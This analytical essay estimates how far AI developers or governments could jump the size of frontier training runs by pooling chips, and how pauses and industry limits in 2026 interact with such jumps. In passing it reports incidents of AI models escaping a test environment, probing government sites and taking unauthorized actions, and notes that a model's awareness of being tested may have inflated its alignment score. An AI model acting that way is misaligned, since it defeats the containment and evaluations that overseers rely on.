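Allowing for the losses from training across many sites, half of OpenAI's fleet could do a pretraining run about 2.5 to 4.5 times the size of today's largest, a gain of 0.6 to 0.9 trend-years. For reinforcement learning, the gain would be 0.9 to 1.2 trend-years. With half of the chips in the country, the US government could gain about 1.6 trend-years in pretraining and 1.9 in reinforcement learning.

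Ordinary runs also need preparation, training and testing, so only the extra time counts against a jump. If OpenAI needed six months more than usual to connect its sites and test the software, it would lose most or all of what it gained in pretraining. So a jump by one company is worthwhile mainly if the company has already done this work for other reasons.

### How a jump borrows from later growth

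Once the largest run uses as large a share of the world's chips as it can get, it can grow only as fast as the stock of chips. The next table compares two hypothetical paths. On both, the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and no run can use more than 32 per cent of it. On the first path, the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, so its share doubles every year. On the second, its share rises to the ceiling in the first year. Run sizes are given as multiples of today's largest run.

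| Year | Share on the trend | Run on the trend | Share after a jump | Run after a jump | Lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2% | 5 | 32% | 80 | 16 times |
| 2 | 4% | 25 | 32% | 200 | 8 times |
| 3 | 8% | 125 | 32% | 500 | 4 times |
| 4 | 16% | 625 | 32% | 1,250 | 2 times |
| 5 | 32% | 3,125 | 32% | 3,125 | none |

The jump brings forward increases that would have happened anyway. Its lead over the trend halves every year, and by year 5 both runs are the same size. From then on, both can grow only 2.5-fold a year. The lead could still have lasting effects, for example if the model from year 1 sped up research.

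Few people expect the stock to grow at this rate for five years. If it grew more slowly while the largest run stayed on trend, the run would reach the ceiling sooner, because more of its growth would have to come from a rising share of the stock.

### When a few developers use most of the chips

The leading developers could use up a different kind of headroom, the room to increase their share of the world's AI compute, within about five years. In a deliberately simple illustration, Josh You of Epoch AI assumes that the two largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, together start with 20 per cent, and that their fleets grow fourfold a year while the world's stock grows threefold. Their combined share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. If four or five companies grew this quickly, they would run out of room sooner.

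After that, the developers' fleets could grow only as fast as the industry produces chips. For growth to continue at fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. You thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

His illustration covers all the two companies' chip use, including serving customers. If each company had 40 per cent of the world's stock and put a tenth of its fleet into its largest run, each run would use 4 per cent of the stock. That is four times today's central estimate for the share, but it would still leave 25-fold headroom.

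Concentration would also make that headroom easier to use. OpenAI had about 11 per cent of the working stock at the end of 2025, so it would have needed chips from several rivals to do a run on a third of the world's chips. A developer with 40 per cent could do such a run on its own chips, without government involvement or renting.

### How headroom grows while the largest run stands still

Headroom also grows when the largest run stops growing while chips keep accumulating. The table starts from the central estimates for the end of 2026 and holds the largest run at its present size for a year.

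| | End of 2026 | A year later, stock grows 2.5-fold | A year later, stock grows 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock (million H100e) | 40 | 100 | 120 |
| Largest run (FLOP) | 1.2e27 | 1.2e27 | 1.2e27 |
| Share | 1% | 0.4% | 0.33% |
| Headroom | 100 | 250 | 300 |
| A run at the old 1% share (FLOP) | 1.2e27 | 3e27 | 3.6e27 |

A developer that returned to the old share after the year would make the largest run 2.5 to 3 times as large. To return to the fivefold trend, it would have to raise the share to about 2 per cent. If algorithms had kept becoming three times as efficient each year, effective compute at the old share would rise by a factor of 7.5 to 9.

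Chip growth during the pause would multiply the headroom by 2.5 to 3, but most of the room for a leap exists without a pause, because the headroom is already a factor of about 100. The increase from a pause is also smaller than the uncertainty about today's share, which puts the headroom anywhere between 30 and 300.

### The dispute over pauses and overhangs

Some critics of pausing AI development argue that it would only store up progress for a sudden release later. *Cruxes for overhang* accepts this only on two conditions. The restriction has to end suddenly, or someone has to evade it, and progress has to be able to catch up with where it would have been. The post sets out four open questions:

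- After a pause, does progress resume at its old rate or catch up with the old trend?
- Does the restriction end suddenly or loosen gradually?
- How far does AI progress itself drive further progress?
- How much worse is delayed but rapid progress than smooth progress?

To test the catch-up question, AI Impacts asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if a developer had trained a model of that size in 2018. At Epoch AI's rate of threefold a year, algorithms improved about 80-fold over the following four years, so a run with GPT-4's compute and 2018 methods would have been worth about an eightieth as much as GPT-4's. Chips alone might restore the old trend after a pause in large runs only, but they would not if the pause had also stopped research.

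The answer to the third question supports the same conclusion. AI products bring in revenue, attract researchers and investment, and supply tools and data for the next generation. A developer that gave up all these benefits during a pause would come out weaker than you would expect from its chips alone, but one that delayed a single run and kept selling its other models would lose little.

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for comparable jumps in other technologies and reports none. A reader's comment on AI Impacts' site replies that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. This objection is reasonable, so the lack of precedents is weak evidence.

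*Against "argument from overhang risk"* criticizes the use of "overhang" for quite different claims. Some people mean that an overhang makes a pause harmful on balance, while others mean only that it makes a pause less useful than it looks. The piece treats a past chip shortage as strong evidence that a pause would not end in a sharp leap. A reader disagrees in the comments, supposing that Nvidia releases three new generations of gaming cards during a three-year pause. If each is four times better than the last, a billion dollars buys 64 times as much computing at the end of the pause as at the start.

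That figure is much too high for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, or about 2.5-fold over three years. The stock of chips can grow much faster, but only if companies keep buying them. A long halt to all AI development might reduce demand enough that chip makers would invest less. A delay to one run doesn't have this effect, because developers still want the chips for customers and research.

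Davidson would prevent a later leap by having developers scale up early, rather than pause, so that no room for one remains. But this also makes powerful systems arrive sooner. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, if human-level AI needs a fixed amount of training, a faster final transition goes with a later arrival, because the weaker systems before it do less to speed up research.

### The delays and limits of 2026

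In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI delayed or stopped some of their own training and proposed limits for the whole industry. These measures restrict different things, so what can still accumulate depends on the measure.

| Measure | What it limits | What can accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | The start of one pretraining run | Chips and better algorithms |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, testing and tool use of its newest models | Chips |
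| Waiting period after training | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Finished but partly unused capability |
| OpenAI's proposed common limits | How well a pretrained model predicts text | Chips and better algorithms |
| Proposed caps on research compute | Chips used to make models more capable | Chips in other work |

Dario Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added principles for legislation and again rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He also announced there that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.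 The company would extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

If the world's stock of compute grows 2.5- to 3-fold a year, it grows only 11 to 14 per cent in six weeks. A run that Nesov guesses at 1.5e27 FLOP could grow to about 1.7e27 at an unchanged share. The delay also frees Anthropic's chips for other work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had finished one set of models and would spend the time on their later training. There is no public evidence either way.

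Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled how much this would delay dangerous capabilities and found a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Both could be right, because Anthropic can lose much of its lead over a rival in six weeks with little change in when the industry reaches a given level, especially as the company's research continues.

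Waiting periods may matter more. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei suggests that a law might start with 60 to 90 days. By Lifland's estimate, the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A waiting period lengthens the gap between a jump in compute and its effect on research, which gives evaluators time to examine the model, but it doesn't limit the size of the run.

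OpenAI paused training in response to incidents. During the summer it stopped some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Its September pause lasted less than two weeks, and the world's stock of compute grows by at most 4 per cent in that time. ChatGPT and the company's service for developers continued during that pause. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Anthropic also suspended some of its training environments and set pretraining researchers to work on security, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

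OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the industry agree in advance on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Such a limit could end suddenly once the milestone was reached, and *Cruxes for overhang* lists a sudden end as one way a restriction could produce a leap. Pachocki hopes for a series of these limits. If the steps between them were small, the series would be close to the gradually rising ceiling that AI Impacts prefers.

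Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that developers would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the algorithms, could then catch up very quickly. They argue that this makes a limit harmful only if the damage from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

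Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that a limit would therefore encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap if the aim is to prevent a jump in compute, because scattered chips do reinforcement learning better than any other kind of training, and under a limit on pretraining alone, a developer could put its whole fleet into it.

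A cap on research compute would close that gap because it would cover all final runs as well as experiments. It needs a definition of research that companies cannot easily evade. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as research than miss work that makes models more capable. The chips under such a cap would stay installed and in use, mostly serving customers. If the developer in Larsen and Dean's example dropped the cap, it could multiply its capabilities research by 3.4 as quickly as it could move customers off those chips. That increase is equal to about nine months of growth on the fivefold trend.

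## How much capability a jump would buy

A training run with ten times the compute may or may not produce a much more capable model than the one before it. Researchers usually break the link between compute and capability into two steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. The drop in loss follows fairly regular laws, but the resulting gain in capability is much harder to predict.

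### From compute to loss

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, averaged over a test text (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-3.5 therefore typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 per cent (e^−0.99), and GPT-4 typically gave it 40 per cent.

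Loss falls as a power of compute, a regularity that Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, counts among the most important empirical findings in the field. In symbols,

L(C) = E + k × C^(−a),

where C is the training compute, k is a constant and a is the exponent. E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because text is partly unpredictable.

Two published versions of the law are well known. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues found an exponent of 0.05 and used no floor. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study fitted

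L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. If a developer divides its compute between model size and data in the best way, the part of the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15.

The table applies both laws to a run of 1.2e27 FLOP, the central estimate for today's largest run. It also includes rows for 5 and 25 times the compute, because the technical losses of training across many sites reduce a tenfold jump in pretraining to an effective jump of about 5 times, and a hundredfold jump to about 25 times.

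| Increase in compute | Fall in loss, 2020 law | Fall in the part above the floor, Chinchilla | Fall in whole loss, Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 8% | 22% | 0.9% |
| 10 times | 11% | 30% | 1.3% |
| 25 times | 15% | 39% | 1.6% |
| 100 times | 21% | 51% | 2.1% |

The two laws differ about tenfold on the whole loss, mainly because of the floor. Neither team had data from runs near this size. Training Chinchilla took about 6e23 FLOP, one two-thousandth of the central estimate.

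OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and the company expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. If the 2020 law held for OpenAI's test set, ten times the compute would lower the loss to 0.68. A fall of 1.3 per cent would lower it only to 0.75. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which estimate is closer because, as Raschka points out, the company plotted its losses against dates, not FLOP.

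Even the larger fall in loss would equal only about six months of OpenAI's recent progress. Cotra and Denain (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. The speed-up may be partly an artefact. thezvi (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but reports that Toby Ord suspects it and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

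### From loss to capability

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with the abilities people care about. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and a better model raises the probability of these tokens from 5 to 50 per cent. The model would then produce the decisive step ten times as often, but the average loss would fall by only 0.0023. Slightly better prediction of punctuation could reduce the loss by the same amount, and no user would notice.

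A small improvement in a model's accuracy per step can greatly raise its success rate on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, completes a 100-step task 5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step it completes the task 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

It is therefore hard to predict which capabilities a model will have at a given loss. OpenAI reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a post that thezvi quotes, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

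Reinforcement learning weakens the link further because it changes what a model can do after the developer has measured its pretraining loss. Kaplan made this point in December 2026 with figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports in detail. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

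| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
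| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so their losses are not comparable (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The scores are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, and the three Sonnet models gain 10.5 points with no change in loss. According to thezvi, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 to 152.

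GPT-4.5 is more fairly compared with GPT-4o than with o3, because OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length before answering and did not do this with GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower, so the earlier comparisons don't show that pretraining has stopped mattering. The gains from pretraining and reasoning training seem to add to each other, so a developer that enlarged only its pretraining run would miss part of the possible gain.

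### What very large runs have bought

Grok 4 gave xAI no clear lead despite the size of its training run. Epoch AI gives it an index score of 147.4, with a range of 144.6 to 150.0. OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, scored 146.8, and GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150.0. Claude Opus 4 scored about four points below Grok 4. This was a small advantage for so large a run, though xAI's methods may be part of the reason.

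The Mythos class, Anthropic's tier of models above Opus, is the best recent evidence that larger scale still improves capability. Anthropic's best models had previously been gaining about 13.6 index points a year. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored about 5.8 points above that trend, according to Anthropic figures quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. That put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, a later model from the smaller tier, was only about one point above the trend.

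It is unclear how much of the lead came from compute, since outside guesses for models of this class range from 3e26 to about 1e27 FLOP. Anthropic credits human research for the gains it can identify, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the company won't publish the details. The model was probably both larger and built with better methods.

Claude Fable 5's lead over other companies' models was small. On Epoch AI's index, it scored 162.5 in June, compared with 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April. By September, Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's own smaller tier, had both a lower loss and a higher score than Fable 5 had in June. Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 may itself have used more than 1e26 FLOP, so better methods may not fully explain its results.

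### A rough exchange rate

Past progress gives a rough idea of how many index points a jump might add. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. The largest runs grew about fivefold a year up to 2025. Together, these raised effective compute about 30-fold a year. Over the same years, the best models' yearly improvement was about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which is 13 points on Epoch AI's current scale. A tenfold increase in effective compute therefore added about nine points.

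GPT-4.5 supports this figure. OpenAI had earlier used about 100 times more compute for each whole version number. If that pattern held for half a version, GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. It scores 10 points above GPT-4o in Anthropic's figures.

The next table shows how many points each jump estimated in earlier sections would add after technical losses, and how many months of progress that equals at 13 points a year.

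| Jump | Effective multiple | Index points | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of OpenAI's fleet, pretraining | 2.5–4.5 | 4–6 | 3–5 |
| Half of OpenAI's fleet, reinforcement learning | 4–7 | 5–7 | 5–7 |
| Half of the chips in the United States, pretraining | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| Half of the chips in the United States, reinforcement learning | 22 | 12 | 11 |
| The whole world stock, pretraining | 25 | 12 | 11 |
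| A hundredfold jump with no losses | 100 | 18 | 16 |

These leads are shorter than the trend-years calculated from compute alone, because ordinary progress includes better algorithms as well as larger runs. They may still be too long. According to Globaia, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 by November, although Epoch AI sometimes recalculates old scores. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5.2 scored 9.5 points higher than Fable 5 had five months earlier. At that pace, a jump worth six points would put a developer only about three months ahead.

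The exchange rate has two other weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities sped up as developers spent more on reinforcement learning, reasoning and inference, so some of the past gain came from compute that pretraining totals leave out. The index also has no natural unit, so ten points near the top may represent a larger or smaller change in useful ability than ten points lower down.

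### Too little data and untested recipes

A much larger pretraining run may not have enough text to learn from, because the dataset normally has to grow with the model. Nesov estimated the possible effect on a model trained in 2028 with 2e28 FLOP, 15 times the compute he then assumed for a leading 2026 model. He expects the 2028 model to use only one in 30 of its weights for each token, compared with one in eight in 2026. This should double the value of the compute, for a total gain of about 30 times.

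Such a run would ideally use about 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the supply of about 200 trillion that Nesov's figures imply. The developer could train on the data about twice and make the model about twice as large as would otherwise be best. Nesov guesses that effective compute would then increase about 20-fold, a gain roughly a third smaller than with enough data.

The same supply would also fall short for a jump today. With models built as Nesov assumes for 2026, a run ten times the central estimate would need about 490 trillion tokens, or 2.5 times the supply, and a hundredfold run would need almost eight times the supply. He thinks developers can repeat data four or five times before it loses most of its value, so a shortage would reduce the gain from either jump without making it pointless. His estimate of the supply is uncertain because developers don't disclose how much video, private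 code or artificial text they have.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks instead of text, and good tasks with reliable scoring are also scarce. Its returns may also be slowing. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, expected pretraining to become attractive again once reasoning reached "log-linear returns", according to Transformer. At that point, each tenfold increase in compute adds only a fixed amount of capability.

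The other limit on a jump is the risk of using an untested training recipe. The further a developer extrapolates from its small test runs, the more likely it is to choose a bad recipe. If a recipe turned out to be 30 per cent less efficient at ten times the scale, the developer would still get seven times the effective compute. An outright failure would waste far more compute.

In reinforcement learning, the risk comes instead from badly designed rewards. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, and Kaplan warns that intense training can magnify the effect of a bad reward in even one of them. 机器之心 reports that some recent cases of models misbehaving were connected with faulty tasks. A jump that used scattered chips would probably rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so it would be especially exposed to this problem.

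Kaplan has some early evidence that larger pretrained models learn good behaviour more easily. Anthropic gave four models of different sizes the same round of later training and then tested them for misaligned behaviour. The score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may have improved its score.

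### Methods that pay off only at scale

A jump could also increase capability by more than its multiplier suggests, because some algorithms work better at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token uses only part of the model. In his example, the design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a run of 1e20 FLOP and four times as efficient in a run of 1e25 FLOP. Its advantage grows by about 1.3 times for each tenfold increase in compute, so a tenfold jump with this design would be equivalent to about a 13-fold jump with an ordinary model.

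Davidson is interested in the reverse case, in which AI systems improve algorithms quickly while the number of chips stays almost fixed. New algorithms would then bring smaller gains than in the past, when compute grew after their discovery. He works through another invented example:

1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 1e25 FLOP.
2. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3e25 FLOP and new algorithms. The old algorithms would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match it, so the new ones appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient.
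3. With only 1e25 FLOP, the new algorithms would have matched an old run of 2.5e25 FLOP. At fixed compute they are therefore 2.5 times as efficient.

He concludes that the difference is probably small in practice, because companies seem to measure their progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time. The difference could be large in a jump, when compute would grow tenfold or more at once. In his example, tripling the compute raises the size of the equivalent old run fourfold, from 2.5e25 to 1e26 FLOP. If the same relation held over a wider range, a tenfold jump in compute would raise it about 18-fold.

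Nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers, and Davidson asks them to publish the data. The bonus would also depend on having algorithms that already work at the new scale. Developers would tend to discard a method that looked useless in their usual small experiments, even if it would help a great deal in a huge run.

### Davidson's two conditions

Davidson's case for a very fast takeoff through reallocation requires that AI able to automate all cognitive work need at most about two orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI able to automate a fifth of it, and that the headroom be at least that large. A developer could then cross the whole gap in one jump.

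To measure these fractions, the *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. It counts AI as able to do a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. The definition also covers the mental part of manual jobs, such as a plumber deciding how to fix a leak.

No public measurement shows how large this gap is. At the exchange rate above, two orders of magnitude are worth about 18 index points, a little less than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which was a large change that took only 14 months. But the benchmarks behind the index mostly contain tasks with easily checked answers, while many jobs depend on judgements that take months to prove right or wrong. The last tasks to automate are also likely to be the hardest. It is possible that two orders of magnitude would be enough to automate all of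 this work, but that would be a surprisingly small gap.

If effective compute kept growing 30-fold a year, ordinary progress would close a gap of two orders of magnitude in about 16 months. A jump that needed a year of preparation, training and testing would therefore save only about four months.

The evidence on headroom is better, and it mostly suggests that the condition is not met. Raw headroom just meets it, at about 100 times, if every AI chip in the world is used. After technical losses, the whole stock is worth about 25 times the largest pretraining run (1.4 orders of magnitude), or about 50 times for reinforcement learning (1.7 orders). Half of the chips in the United States would give 1.1 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, and half of OpenAI's fleet would give 0.4 to 0.8. Even Davidson's more generous hypothetical example of scale-dependent algorithms would raise the pretraining figure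 only from 25 times to about 58.

A government could close a gap of one order of magnitude, and a leading company could close most of it. Davidson's mechanism could therefore still matter late in the transition, when AI can already do most cognitive work and only a small gap remains.

### One large run or more research

A developer that can redirect millions of chips may get more capability by using them for research. 凤凰网 reports McCandlish as saying that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs grow little. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 1e26 FLOP in a single run. But he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

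At the sixfold yearly rate, 100 days of research make algorithms about 1.6 times as efficient. If OpenAI stopped all research for 100 days and moved its research chips, about half its fleet, into one pretraining run, it would give up that gain for a run 2.5 to 4.5 times the size of today's largest. The larger run looks better at first, but the lost research would hurt every later model, while the run's advantage would last only until ordinary runs reached the same size.

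If AI made research twice as fast, so that efficiency grew 36-fold a year, 100 days of research would raise efficiency 2.7-fold, which is already within the range for the large run. However, adding chips to research would probably bring diminishing returns, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

The chips could also run AI researchers. Davidson's report cites a standard estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 1e15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of one H100. By that estimate, the 4 million H100e needed for a tenfold run would have the raw computing power of 4 million brains. The comparison is loose, and that many AI researchers would need many other chips for their experiments. A tenfold run would also produce a model with about three times as many weights, so the same chips could run only about a third as many copies of it.

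The choice between using chips for research and using them for one larger run depends partly on what Davidson calls r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is above 1, better AI improves algorithms fast enough for progress to accelerate even with a fixed number of chips. Using chips for research would then bring compounding gains that a single large run could not match, and a developer could make a sudden leap in capability without changing the size of its largest run or that run's share of world compute. If r is below 1, progress on fixed hardware gradually slows, and a larger run becomes relatively more attractive.
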